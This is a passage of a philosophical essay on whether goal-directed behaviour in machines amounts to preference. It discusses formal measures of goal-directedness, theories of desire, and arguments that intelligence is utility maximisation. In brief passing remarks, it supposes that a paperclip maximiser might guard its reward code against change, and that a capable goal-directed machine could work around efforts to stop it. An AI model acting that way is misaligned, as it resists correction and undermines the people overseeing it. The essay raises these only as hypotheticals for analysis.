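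The table below compares the three criteria. The entries for the robot and the chess programs apply the definitions to cases their inventors did not consider.

| Case | Tends to return to a target (*The ground of optimization*) | Simpler description (Orseau and colleagues) | Would adapt if its actions had other effects (Kenton and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Yes | Device | No |
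| Bottle cap | No | Device | No |
| Thermostat | Yes, with its heater and room | Borderline | No |
| Blue-minimising robot | Yes, in ordinary surroundings | Device, after the hologram | No |
| Chess lookup table | Yes, with a board and opponent | Agent | No |
| Searching chess engine | Yes, with a board and opponent | Agent | Yes, if it receives the new rules |

The thermostat fails the last test because it would not adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. At 18 degrees it would switch the heater on, the room would get colder, and it would leave the heater running. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They say the same of most programs trained by reinforcement learning. The policy no longer changes after training, so it is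 not an agent by itself, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment. On this view, simple systems often owe much of their goal-directedness to whatever made them.

Whether a system counts as an agent depends on where one draws its boundary and how one draws the causal diagram. Kenton and colleagues' procedure needs separate variables for the rules that govern the ice, the cheese and the mouse's choices. Two of Kenton's co-authors, Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt, later joined others in arguing that one can describe the same mouse with or without these variables, and that the procedure finds an agent only when the description includes them.

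### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

That later paper, *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), replaces the yes-or-no answer with a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness. The paper follows Dennett in treating a goal as something an observer uses to predict behaviour. The score measures how much better we can predict what a system does by assuming it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random.

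The calculation needs predictions for agents of every skill level, since a clumsy mouse can still be trying to reach the cheese. For each achievable level of success, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it. This assumes nothing about the mouse beyond how well it does. They then pick the one that best predicts the actual behaviour. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that this policy gives to the system's actual choices, minus the same average for random guessing.

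With two options the formula is short. Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, the mouse can see where it is, and it goes towards the cheese with probability p. The best prediction is then that it will go towards the cheese with probability p, and random guessing gives each option a half. So the score is:

p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + ln 2

50% towards the cheese: −0.693 + 0.693 = 0  
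90% towards the cheese: −0.325 + 0.693 = 0.368  
100% towards the cheese: 0 + 0.693 = 0.693

The score is in nats, a unit of information based on natural logarithms, and 0.693 nats is one bit. MacDermott and colleagues calculate the 80% case themselves and get 0.19. The score rises slowly at first because a mouse that is right only slightly more often than chance is almost as hard to predict as a coin toss.

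A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.693. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest making the score negative when the system does worse than chance. Without that change, the measure keeps even less information than the arrow from the previous section. The arrow distinguished a utility function from its opposite, while the unsigned score leaves open which of the two the system is pursuing.

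Doubling every utility leaves the score unchanged, as it should, and a system scores zero for any outcome it cannot affect. But the maximum score grows with the number of decisions and options, so a score of 2 means little without knowing those numbers.

MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure of goal-directedness in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, with a cliff along the top and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it. The score for the intended goal fell from 2.4 when the agent acted at random 10% of the time to 0.20 at 50%, and it was close to zero at 70%. They also made the goal easier by enlarging the target area, which makes success weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing the goal. An optimal agent's score fell from 37.8 with the smallest of four targets to 16.8 with the second largest, then rose slightly to 18.9 with the largest.

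The same paper shows that if a decision affects a later outcome only through some intermediate step, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate step as for the outcome. For example, if ordering wire affects the number of paperclips only through the amount of wire in the store, the controller looks at least as goal-directed towards wire as towards paperclips. The score therefore cannot identify which of the two is the controller's terminal goal, the one it pursues for its own sake.

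Shah's construction gives any policy a utility function that it maximises, and the same problem arises here if one measures a system's goal-directedness towards its own actions. Every policy that never chooses at random then gets the maximum score, including the twitching robot's. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals over other variables, such as where the mouse ends up. For the same reason, they think measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would reveal little. The score also depends on the situations that actually arise, so it would not distinguish the chess table from the search engine until the rules changed.

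### Looking inside

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, wanted a measure that would be easier to compute and could use a system's internals. They compare three ways of producing a policy: picking one at random, finding one that is near-optimal for a random reward function, and doing the same with a sparse reward function, where only a few states carry any reward and the policy has to plan further ahead. A policy's goal-directedness is how many times more likely it is to come from the more purposeful of two processes than from the less purposeful one. If the two were equally likely to begin with, and a trained classifier gives a policy an 80% chance of coming from the more purposeful one, its score is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

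Xu and Rivera first tested this on 10,000 randomly generated toy worlds, each with ten states and four actions. Half the policies were optimal for some reward and half were random. The most useful clue was whether a policy ever stayed in the same state, which random policies did more often. Policies with higher scores also tended to keep more states within reach. Xu and Rivera connect both features to power-seeking, since an agent that can reach more states can usually achieve more.

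They then trained copies of the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Meta's language model, on mathematics problems. Some copies received feedback on every token (a word or piece of a word), and others on just one random token in each text. A classifier learned to distinguish the two kinds by their internal activity. It also ordered models trained on a different set of problems by how many tokens had received feedback, placing those with ten-token feedback between the one-token and every-token models.

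This is reasonable evidence that the kind of feedback leaves a trace inside a model that a classifier can recognise elsewhere, but much weaker evidence about goals. Sparse rewards in the toy worlds favour policies that plan ahead, but it isn't obvious that a language model given feedback on one token in each text has to plan more than a model given feedback on every token. Xu and Rivera call their results preliminary and say it is hard to establish the correct answers needed to check such a classifier.

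### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measure can be objective. One of their technical objections uses an example in which a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse will end up in it whichever way it goes. They suggest that whether this mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how one sets up the model. But if the goal is just to end up in the black hole, every policy achieves it equally well, so MacDermott and colleagues' definition gives zero. Zero means only that the behaviour provides no evidence of the goal, which seems right.

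Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse may be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it is unclear whether a mouse that wants cheese only with olives counts as wanting cheese. A tennis player who wins may have been trying to win, or to win within an hour. Each description gives a different set of outcomes to measure, and the behaviour may fit several of them. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They also object that existing measures assume a single agent. With two mice that each respond to the other, the calculation quickly becomes too large to carry out.

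MacDermott and colleagues had already said that their score depends heavily on the choice of variables, and that a low score may only mean that nobody measured the right one. One possible reply to the charge of subjectivity is that the score is always relative to a stated goal, so the interpretation is explicit, and two people who state the same goal and use the same model will get the same number. Momentum is not subjective either, even though a passenger sitting on a moving train has momentum relative to the platform and none relative to the carriage.

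I think the reply works for the measure but leaves part of the objection standing.

Physics has an exact rule for converting a passenger's momentum relative to the platform into momentum relative to the train, but we have no comparable rule for converting a score for cheese into a score for food, or for choosing between them. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) goes further and doubts that we can distinguish agents from non-agents by their behaviour, even in principle, because there are generally many ways to interpret a given system as an agent.

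### What survives of the momentum comparison

Goal-directed systems correct for disturbances, unlike objects that are merely moving. A deflected satellite stays on its new course, but a thermostat turns on the heating when an open window cools the room, and a chess engine finds another route to mate when the first is blocked. This difference matters to anyone trying to stop a capable goal-directed machine, because it may work around an intervention that would permanently divert a moving object.

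The comparison was also meant to suggest that a system can move towards an outcome without having any attitude towards it, and the tests give no reason to reject that. The searching engine passes all three criteria in the table, but this requires only that it select moves by their consequences and adjust when the consequences change. This could be called "wanting", the word the AI researcher Nate Soares uses for the reliable pursuit of an outcome despite obstacles, but the word then adds nothing to the description of the behaviour. Romeo passes the same tests, so if he prefers being with Juliet in a sense in which the engine does not prefer checkmate, the difference must lie in something other than his ability to get round the wall.

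## What a human preference adds to a direction

What sets Romeo apart from the chess engine may be that he evaluates what he is steering towards. The argument that preference requires more than steering has three premises:

1. A utility function fixes only which outcomes a system tends to bring about.
2. To prefer something in the human sense is to hold an evaluative attitude, which means regarding one thing as better than another.
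3. The tendency can exist without the attitude.

It follows that goal-directed behaviour does not imply preference.

This conclusion already follows from premises 2 and 3. Premise 1, which the twitching robot illustrates, extends it to utility functions. Premise 3 is only that the tendency *can* exist without the attitude, so a single possible case would establish it. That case would not show that any particular machine has the tendency without the attitude.

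### Desire as a disposition

Philosophers have written more about desire than about preference, but the two are close, since preferring tea to coffee is at least roughly wanting tea more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory of desire treats it as a disposition to act, with no evaluation required. If Nora wants tea, she is disposed to get some. She will usually also enjoy the thought of tea and think about it often, but the theory requires neither. Anyone who accepts this theory and thinks of preference as stronger desire will reject premise 2.

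The simplest form of the theory attributes too many desires. It implies that a woman with a stutter wants to stutter, because she is disposed to. The philosopher Michael Smith avoids this by defining desire partly in terms of belief. On his definition, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. Robert Stalnaker similarly defines desiring an outcome as being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Someone who wants a mango, for example, goes to the fridge if she thinks there is one there and to the shop if she thinks there isn't. The woman with the stutter is not disposed to do whatever she believes would make her stutter, so neither definition implies that she wants to.

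Smith also relies on the idea that beliefs and desires have opposite directions of fit, which philosophers usually trace to Elizabeth Anscombe. In her example, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the basket doesn't match the shopper's list, the mistake is in the basket, but if it doesn't match the detective's list, the mistake is in the list. A desire is like the shopper's list, and a belief is like the detective's.

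A thermostat seems to have both directions of fit. Its temperature reading changes to match the room, while its setting stays at 20 degrees and the room changes to match it. Whether the setting counts as a desire depends on what "fit" means, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports little sign of agreement on that. On one reading, desires tend to cause the world to match them, which is true of the setting. On another, the world *ought* to match them. That reading requires an evaluation, because someone has to count a room at 18 degrees as wrong, and the obvious candidate is the householder.

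Dennis Stampe argued that even Smith's version attributes too many desires. A nervous tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make her double fault, and the thought itself disposes her to serve that way, though she doesn't want to double fault. But Smith's definition requires her to be disposed to do *whatever* she believes would cause a double fault, and she may not be disposed to step over the baseline or hit the ball into the net.

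Ruth Millikan and David Papineau developed another version, which identifies a desire with a state whose function is to produce action. On this version, the tennis player's belief is not a desire to double-fault, because causing double faults is not its function. But the thermostat's setting does have the function of bringing the room to 20 degrees, so the appeal to function adds nothing evaluative.

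### Choosing and evaluating

Economists also leave attitudes out of their account of preference. In revealed preference theory, which Paul Samuelson began in 1938, economists infer people's preferences from what they buy at given prices. On the strictest reading, preferring pears to apples just means choosing pears when apples are available, so a paperclip maximiser has preferences in the same sense that people do.

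The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Romeo, for example, drinks poison beside Juliet because he thinks she is dead. He does not prefer death to leaving Verona with her, which he could have done if he had waited a little longer. Someone who knew only what he chose and what he could have had would wrongly conclude that he preferred death.

Hausman sees a preference as a total comparative evaluation. It is comparative because it ranks one option against another, and total because it reflects everything the person considers relevant. For example, Ana may enjoy the mountains more than the coast but prefer the coast this year because her sister will be there.

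Of the accounts discussed here, this one is closest to premise 2, and it does not require any feeling. That makes the paperclip maximiser a harder case than it first appears. Its scores compare options, and they are total in a sense because nothing else influences its choices. But it is unclear whether computing a score amounts to an evaluation. The clerk who compared the two presses was applying somebody else's standard, so his comparison did not mean that he himself held the new one to be better. Someone who thinks the maximiser has preferences could reply that the clerk's own interests show that the standard is not his, whereas the maximiser has no other interests that could show its standard to be borrowed.

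### Pleasure, goodness and learning

Some philosophers think the evaluative element of a desire lies in feeling. On a pleasure-based theory, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case and displeasure when it seems not to be. Galen Strawson argued that there could be creatures that feel but have no disposition to act, and that they would still seem to want whatever would please them. If he is right, a desire is different from a tendency to bring something about. On this view, a paperclip maximiser would have desires only if it could feel, and the usual description of it doesn't imply that it can.

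In *Pleasure and Desire*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers distinguishes desires that involve feeling from goal states, and says many philosophers confuse the two. He also thinks pleasure and displeasure play a part in almost all human decisions. If so, people could easily assume that a machine with goal states has feelings too, since the two nearly always occur together in humans.

Other theories connect desire with goodness. The simplest is that to desire something is to believe it is good. David Lewis showed that one version of this idea conflicts with a standard form of decision theory. Suppose that how much a woman wants to go to a meeting always equals her confidence that going would be good. In that form of decision theory, the value of going is calculated assuming that she goes, so learning that she will go should not change it. Her confidence that going would be good must therefore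 stay the same too.

Let her begin by thinking it 50% likely that she will go and 50% likely that going would be good, with neither affecting the other. That gives four equally likely cases. She then learns only that at least one of the two is true, which rules out the case in which she stays at home and going would not have been good. Three cases remain:

Confidence that going would be good: 2/3  
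The same, supposing that she goes: 1/2

If she now learns that she will go, her confidence that going would be good falls from 2/3 to 1/2, but her desire to go should not change. So the desire and the belief cannot always be equal.

Stampe and Graham Oddie defend a different version of the link with goodness. They hold that to desire something is for it to *appear* good, much as someone can look like Mikhail Gorbachev without your believing that he is. An appearance is not a belief, so Lewis's argument doesn't apply. But rats seem to want to get away from cats without seeming to represent anything as good, and according to an objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is unclear why people should be different. This is a problem for theories on which desire requires some idea of goodness. It is less serious for premise 2 if an evaluation can be as simple as finding something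 pleasant or frightening.

Timothy Schroeder's theory requires neither kind of evaluation. He identifies desire with a form of unconscious learning driven by the brain's reward system. An organism desires something if it uses representations of that thing to drive this learning. A creature could therefore desire sunny days without feeling or doing anything about the weather, which many people find hard to accept. The theory also implies that whether a paperclip maximiser desires paperclips would depend on how it learns. It might desire them if it used its paperclip count to adjust its own habits, but a machine with a fixed program could pursue paperclips just as well without desiring them.

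### Endorsing one's own desires

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that people are distinguished by their attitude to their own desires. Wanting a cigarette is a first-order desire, and wanting not to want cigarettes is a second-order desire. Frankfurt used the term "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act, and he called a creature with no such volitions a wanton. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* quotes the line that the wanton "does not care about his will".

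Frankfurt compared two drug addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug but wants not to crave it, and the craving is too strong for him. The wanton addict may also both want the drug and want to avoid it, but, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Frankfurt II* explains, he has no preference about which desire he acts on. An observer might see both men take the drug in exactly the same way.

Frankfurt allowed that a wanton can reason and work out how to get what he wants, so the wanton is a useful model for the paperclip maximiser, which is very good at finding means but doesn't evaluate whether paperclips are worth making. However, the maximiser might protect the code that rewards it for making paperclips, since a version of itself that pursued staples would make fewer of them. That looks like a second-order desire, though only as a means to more paperclips. Many human second-order desires are also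 only means. For example, a man may want not to act on his urge to shout at a drunk outside only because he doesn't want rocks thrown at his window.

Gary Watson's more basic objection, in *Free Agency* (1975), is that a second-order desire is only one more desire. If a man can be a wanton about his craving, he can equally be a wanton about his wish to be rid of it. Adding a third-order desire moves the problem up a level, and so on without end. Frankfurt answered that a person can identify decisively with one of his desires, so that no further question arises. But a person cannot settle the question just by deciding that it is settled, and if he has no reason to stop at one level rather than another, the decision looks arbitrary.

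Watson distinguished what people value from what they feel moved to do. In one of his examples, a mother has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, but even while the urge lasts, she does not value the child's drowning at all. His objection therefore counts against Frankfurt's account of the evaluative attitude but supports the idea that such an attitude exists. It also suggests that engineers could not give a machine a stance just by adding a program that scores its goals, because that would only add another score.

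Frankfurt's condition would be too strong as an account of preference. He counted animals and young children as wantons, but a toddler who pushes away the spinach and reaches for the banana surely prefers the banana. Frankfurt was trying to explain what a person is and what makes the will free, and those may require more than preference does.

The table shows what the main accounts imply about three cases. Their defenders mostly did not discuss the thermostat or the paperclip maximiser, so those entries come from applying each account's definition.

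| Account | Thermostat | Paperclip maximiser | Unwilling addict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition guided by belief (Smith) | No desire, unless its reading counts as a belief | Wants paperclips | Wants the drug, and wants to be rid of the craving |
| Revealed preference (Samuelson) | Prefers 20 degrees, if switching counts as choosing | Prefers more paperclips | Prefers taking the drug |
| Total comparative evaluation (Hausman) | No preference | Prefers paperclips only if computing a score is evaluating | May prefer to abstain |
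| Pleasure (Strawson) | No desire | Wants paperclips only if it can feel | Wants the drug if the prospect pleases him |
| Apparent goodness (Stampe, Oddie) | No desire | Wants paperclips only if they seem good to it | Wants the drug if it seems good, even if he believes it is bad |
| Reward-based learning (Schroeder) | No desire | Wants paperclips only if they drive its learning | Wants the drug |
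| Endorsement (Frankfurt) | No stance | Wanton, unless guarding its code counts | Wants the drug but does not endorse the craving |

Addiction is the best reason to accept premise 2 for people. An addict acts against what he thinks best, and he would say so himself. An economist who looks only at his choices has no way to record that conflict.

### The man who turns on radios

The best-known example in support of premise 3 comes from the philosopher Warren Quinn, who imagined a man disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off. The man isn't hoping to hear music, news or anything else, and he sees nothing good in the radio's being on. Quinn himself used the example to argue that a bare disposition like this gives the man no reason to turn on a radio.

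We can make the disposition as flexible as we like. If the switch is stuck, the man finds a screwdriver, and if the battery is dead, he buys another. He then pursues the outcome much as the searching chess engine pursues checkmate, but he still seems to lack something that a music lover has.

Quinn's example is persuasive partly because the man has other aims and the radios interrupt them, which makes his disposition look like a compulsion. Suppose he had no other aims, spent all his savings on radios and chose his holidays by where he might find silent ones. Many people would then say that he loves turning on radios, whatever he told them. The paperclip maximiser is more like this single-minded man. Quinn's case is therefore good evidence that flexible pursuit does not have to involve evaluation, but weaker evidence about a system with only one aim.

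A critic might also say that Quinn assumes what he needs to show. Quinn stipulates that the man sees nothing good in what he does, but someone who thinks a desire is just a disposition to act may doubt that the man lacks anything a desire requires. Experiments on real animals are harder to dismiss this way.

### "Wanting" and "liking" in the brain

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues found that the brain processes that make an animal pursue a reward are partly separate from those that make it enjoy one. They measured enjoyment by filming faces. Rats stick out their tongues and lick when they taste sugar, and gape when they taste something bitter, and human babies do much the same. The researchers dripped solutions into the rats' mouths, so the results did not depend on whether a rat would look for food.

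In experiments that Berridge and Terry Robinson reviewed in 1998, researchers used a toxin to destroy nearly all the dopamine in parts of rats' brains. Dopamine is a chemical that carries signals between brain cells, and many scientists had thought it made rewards pleasant. The rats stopped eating and would have starved beside their food without tube feeding, but their faces still showed normal reactions to sweet and bitter tastes.

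Those rats showed the reverse of what premise 3 needs, which is pursuit without enjoyment. Other experiments came closer. Berridge and other colleagues studied mice with a genetic change that left more dopamine between their brain cells. These mice ran to a sweet reward more directly and with fewer distractions than ordinary mice, but showed no more signs of liking it. In an earlier experiment, electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus made rats eat without increasing the signs of pleasure they showed when tasting sugar.

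Berridge puts "wanting" in quotation marks when he means the pull of a reward, which these changes affect. Ordinary wanting also involves thinking about an outcome and planning to reach it, which the experiments did not remove or create. The experiments show that a reward's pull can increase when enjoyment does not, but they don't show that an animal can pursue something without any evaluative attitude to it, because the altered mice seemed to like sugar about as much as other mice did.

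The findings matter most for theories that connect desire with pleasure. Preference in Hausman's sense can exist without pleasure, as when someone prefers a painful operation to a slow death. The mice may have evaluated the sweet reward more highly in some way that did not show in their faces, though it is hard to say what evidence would support this.

### Is the disposition enough?

David Hume held that reason alone never moves anyone to act, and his followers tend to define desire as whatever does. They may say that a desire is only a disposition to act. Philip Pettit's *Desire* (1998) describes an account of this kind, which characterises desire by its role, with belief, in producing action and not by any particular feeling. On such an account, Quinn's man wants the radios on. His desire is unusual, but many people find the desire to collect stamps just as hard to understand.

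One difficulty for this view is that dispositions seem to vary more than desires do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who wants a child called Cecilia to do well. He may be readier to act for her benefit when he is awake and cheerful than when he is tired and low, but it would be strange to say that he cares less about her when he is tired. The Humean can reply that the desire is the disposition he has under normal conditions, but then has to say which conditions are normal. The natural answer is the conditions in which he acts as much as he really cares, but this assumes that caring is something other than the disposition to act.

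Even if the Humean is right about the word "desire", little changes. Nora's desire for tea usually comes with enjoyment, attention and the thought that tea would be a good idea. A machine might have a similar disposition with none of these. The conclusion would then be that goal-directed behaviour does not imply the other things that usually accompany a human desire. This is less striking than the original conclusion, but we still could not infer how a machine regards a result from what the machine does.

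Interpretationists raise a different objection. On their view, associated with Donald Davidson, a creature has a desire if its behaviour as a whole makes it reasonable to interpret it as having one, and there is no further fact to find. The typical signs of desire include pleasure and displeasure, beliefs about what is good, and interest in relevant news. Romeo talks about Juliet even when talking brings him no closer to her, and despairs when he thinks she is dead, whereas a chess engine in a lost position just goes on choosing moves. An interpretationist can therefore accept that steering alone is not enough for preference, but hold that a machine with the whole range of signs would have preferences.

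An interpretationist who relies only on how well desires fit a person's choices faces a harder problem. The man who always takes the chocolate might want it, or he might want to avoid it and consistently choose against his own desires, and both readings fit his choices equally well. Davidson would rule out the second reading because he thought interpreters must assume people are broadly rational, but then he is relying on that assumption as well as the fit to determine what the man wants.

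### Effects or internal states

Participants in a LessWrong discussion debated whether a machine's preferences are the effects it has on the world or states inside it. One wanted to make the idea of a goal as simple as possible and proposed that a system's goals are the events it tends to bring about, whatever it "has in mind". A critic objected that volcanoes, protons and earthquakes would then have goals.

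The proposer accepted that one can describe an earthquake as having preferences but, much like Dennett, saw no point in doing so when a physical explanation is just as simple. Evolution is just as mindless, but it can be useful to speak of it as if it preferred some outcomes.

The critic replied with an example of two machines that paint everything blue. Someone installs a button that alters human brains so that everything looks blue. The first machine presses the button and stops painting, but the second ignores it and keeps painting. The critic was willing to say that the second machine simply paints, but thought the first was different because, across many such changes, it always did whatever made the most things look blue to people. The critic concluded that a goal is an internal state that causes such behaviour. The effects are evidence of the state, but the state could exist even if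 the machine never managed to produce them.

The proposer still doubted that preferences are distinct parts of a machine. Suppose an AI sets out to build a shell around the Sun. One could describe its preference as "surround the Sun" or as "if there is a Sun, surround it", and as long as there is a Sun, the choice hardly seems to matter. The critic answered that what the AI would do without a Sun does not depend on how anyone describes it. One could in principle put the AI somewhere without a Sun and see whether it tried to make one.

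The critic is right that we can't tell what a machine's goal is from its actual effects alone, as the two noughts-and-crosses programs also showed. But the example doesn't show that every goal is a separate component. The AI's behaviour without a Sun might depend on many parts of the program, none of which represents a goal. And even if engineers found a state that made the AI build a new Sun, they would still have to ask whether the AI regarded having a Sun as better.

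Neither participant was trying to answer that question. The proposer distinguished preferences an observer can infer by treating a system as rational from preferences the system experiences as desires, or would experience if it understood itself well enough. The painting machines gave no definite evidence about experienced preferences. Both participants agreed to set these aside because they wanted to know what a machine would do.

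*Autonomy, utility, and desire; against consequentialism in AI design*, another forum post, distinguishes an agent's desires from its empirical and reflective goals. Desires are the agent's internal representation of its goals, which it uses to plan. Empirical goals are the ones an observer might infer from watching the agent for a long time. Reflective goals are the ones the agent would settle on if it revised its goals by some internal process. The post argues that a utility function fitted to an agent's behaviour gives at most an empirical goal, and that the agent may have no matching desire.

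The post's example is an enlightened being in Buddhism, who acts with spontaneous compassion and has no desires. A utility function that described everything this being did might be too complex for the being to store or compute. In that case, the function could not be a desire in the post's sense, although the being would act exactly as if it had that desire.

The paperclip controller, by contrast, uses its scoring line to plan, so it has a desire as the post defines the word. But that definition requires only representation and planning, which a searching chess engine also has. Reflective goals, which an agent reaches by revising its own goals, do not by themselves show a stance either. The post describes this revision as optimising for certain conditions, and Watson's objection to second-order desires applies equally to those conditions. If the controller rewrote its goals to satisfy them,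 it would have one more target, and we would still need a reason to think it valued meeting that target.

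## Whether intelligence is utility maximisation

Some people would deny that intelligence can be separated from preference, because they think intelligence is maximising a utility function. If they are right, every intelligent system ranks outcomes and acts on the ranking, and asking whether it also has preferences may seem pedantic. They argue partly from a definition of intelligence as success in achieving goals, and partly from the losses an agent risks if its choices fit no utility function.

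### Success in many environments

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter looked for what psychologists' definitions of intelligence have in common. Many of the definitions describe an individual who succeeds at something in partly unfamiliar surroundings. Legg and Hutter concluded that intelligence measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their definition does not mention awareness or wanting, though some of the psychologists' definitions did. J. Drever had required at least a dim awareness that one's behaviour is relevant to an objective, and Robert Sternberg had spoken of achieving whatever you want in life.

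Their formula for an agent's intelligence is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E

π is the agent, represented as a policy. An environment μ receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. E contains every environment that a computer program could generate and whose total reward stays below a fixed limit. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it on a chosen reference computer. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, 2^(−K(μ)), so simpler environments count more. The weighted sum of the agent's expected rewards, Υ (upsilon), is its universal intelligence.

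Suppose there were only two environments, one with a 3-bit program and one with a 5-bit program. Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/32. One agent expects a reward of 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.2 in the complex one, while another expects 0.5 and 1:

First agent: 0.9/8 + 0.2/32 = 0.119  
Second agent: 0.5/8 + 1/32 = 0.094

The first agent is more intelligent by this measure, even though the second earns more total reward. The real sum covers infinitely many environments.

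AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by Hutter, has the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. It is therefore an expected utility maximiser whose utility is reward. This is probably the strongest form of the view that intelligence is utility maximisation, since perfect intelligence and perfect maximisation coincide.

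Intelligence and utility maximisation coincide partly because of how Legg and Hutter defined their measure, and the scores depend heavily on the choice of reference computer. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that, for any environment, one can choose a computer that makes an agent's score depend almost entirely on its performance there. If chess had a very short program on the chosen computer and everything else had a long one, Stockfish would score as a near-perfect intelligence. Legg and Hutter suggested restricting the choice, perhaps to the computers with the fewest internal states. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. Nobody can calculate the score exactly either, because no program can work out Kolmogorov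 complexity in general, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) treats the formula only as a theoretical definition.

### Whose goal is it?

In Legg and Hutter's account, the reward comes from the environment. They considered building a goal into the agent, but this would have limited each agent to one goal, and they wanted to be able to tell the agent what to aim for. Language would have demanded too much of the agent, since it doesn't work well with animals such as dogs and cats, so they used a reward signal instead.

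The formula therefore measures how well an agent serves whatever goal it is given. A paperclip maximiser that ignored its rewards would do badly, because in an environment that rewarded winning at draughts it would look for wire to make paperclips instead of trying to win. It might score well if it expected good draughts players to receive wire, but the score would measure only how well it played, not its reason for playing. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) notes that the definition places no restrictions on an agent's inner workings, beyond the ability to produce outputs and receive inputs that include a reward. An agent that cared about none of the tasks could in principle get the same score as one that cared about them a great deal.

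Legg and Hutter also allowed that an agent might be intelligent "in an abstract sense" without any objective or any desire to use its intelligence. They set this possibility aside because such intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequences. That is a sensible reason to leave it out of a test, but it doesn't show that intelligence requires a goal.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) proposed a rival definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. This definition takes into account what a system knew at the start, how much experience it needed, how wide a range of tasks it can learn, and how far those tasks differ from what it has already met. Chollet thought that skill alone was poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can raise it as much as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. We can infer that a woman who plays chess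 well is good at learning, since nobody is born knowing chess, but we can't infer this about a chess program. According to Chollet, people who call the program intelligent are confusing it with the work of the programmers who produced it.

The two definitions are closer than they first appear. Legg and Hutter also thought that solving a hard problem at once shows experience more than intelligence, and that trying a vast number of solutions might eventually succeed without much intelligence. But Chollet's definition makes it easier to see how intelligence could be separated from preference. A task needs a standard of success, but an examiner can supply it, so a system could learn chess, draughts and tax law very efficiently without itself preferring any outcome to another.

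Chollet's definition may also be incomplete. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by the word reduces to it.

One participant in a forum debate said that intelligence cannot be meaningfully defined without a utility function, and that if people are roughly rational, they must roughly have utility functions. The participant imagined a chess program that sometimes uses quick rules such as "check when you can" and sometimes searches ten moves ahead. Its decisions are not all rational, but it still has a utility function, which is to win the game.

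A critic replied, much as Shah does, that anyone can fit a utility function to any agent by adding enough detail. The participant answered that the function should apply to whole possible universes rather than to choices, and that the agent should be very good at maximising it, which no trivial function would satisfy. But the participant had no final formula, and thought it might need to favour simple functions. Even with a formula, the proposal would identify the goal that best makes sense of a system's competence, but would not show that competence requires evaluating that goal.

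### A money pump

The other argument for the view does not depend on a definition. Its best-known form is the money pump, a series of trades that takes money from an agent with inconsistent preferences. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates it with pizza. Suppose a diner prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion, and will pay one cent to swap a slice for one she prefers. She starts with a mushroom slice and a dollar:

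1. She pays a cent to swap mushroom for pineapple, and has 99 cents.
2. She pays a cent to swap pineapple for onion, and has 98 cents.
3. She pays a cent to swap onion for mushroom, and has 97 cents.

She now has the same kind of pizza she started with and three cents less, even though she preferred each new pizza to the one she gave up, and the trader can repeat the cycle. No utility function fits her choices, because it would have to assign onion a higher number than pineapple, pineapple a higher number than mushroom, and mushroom a higher number than onion. Her preferences violate transitivity, one of the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Philosophers have devised similar traps for agents that violate the other axioms, though some of these need further assumptions about how the agent plans ahead.

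The computer scientist Steve Omohundro inferred that an AI capable of improving itself would remove weaknesses of this kind, because they waste resources it could use for its goals. It would therefore tend to end up acting on a consistent utility function. Yudkowsky similarly argues that an agent that never throws things away for nothing must act as if it had consistent probabilities and utilities, and he expects a sufficiently advanced AI to look that way to us. The philosopher Adam Bales sets out the argument in steps. An agent that does not maximise expected utility is open to a series of trades that leaves it with a sure loss. Being open to such losses would interfere with acting competently. Sophisticated systems are likely to be competent, so they are likely to behave as if they maximised expected utility.

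Bales thinks this argument fails, but its failure leads him to recommend using several models of advanced AI side by side. He also suggests that working out what goals, if any, such a system is likely to develop is sometimes more important than formalising how it makes decisions.

### Is the loss a reason to change?

The diner lost three cents for nothing, but she considered each of the three swaps an improvement. One forum poster asks why she should revise her tastes because of the loss instead of reconsidering the loss in light of her tastes.

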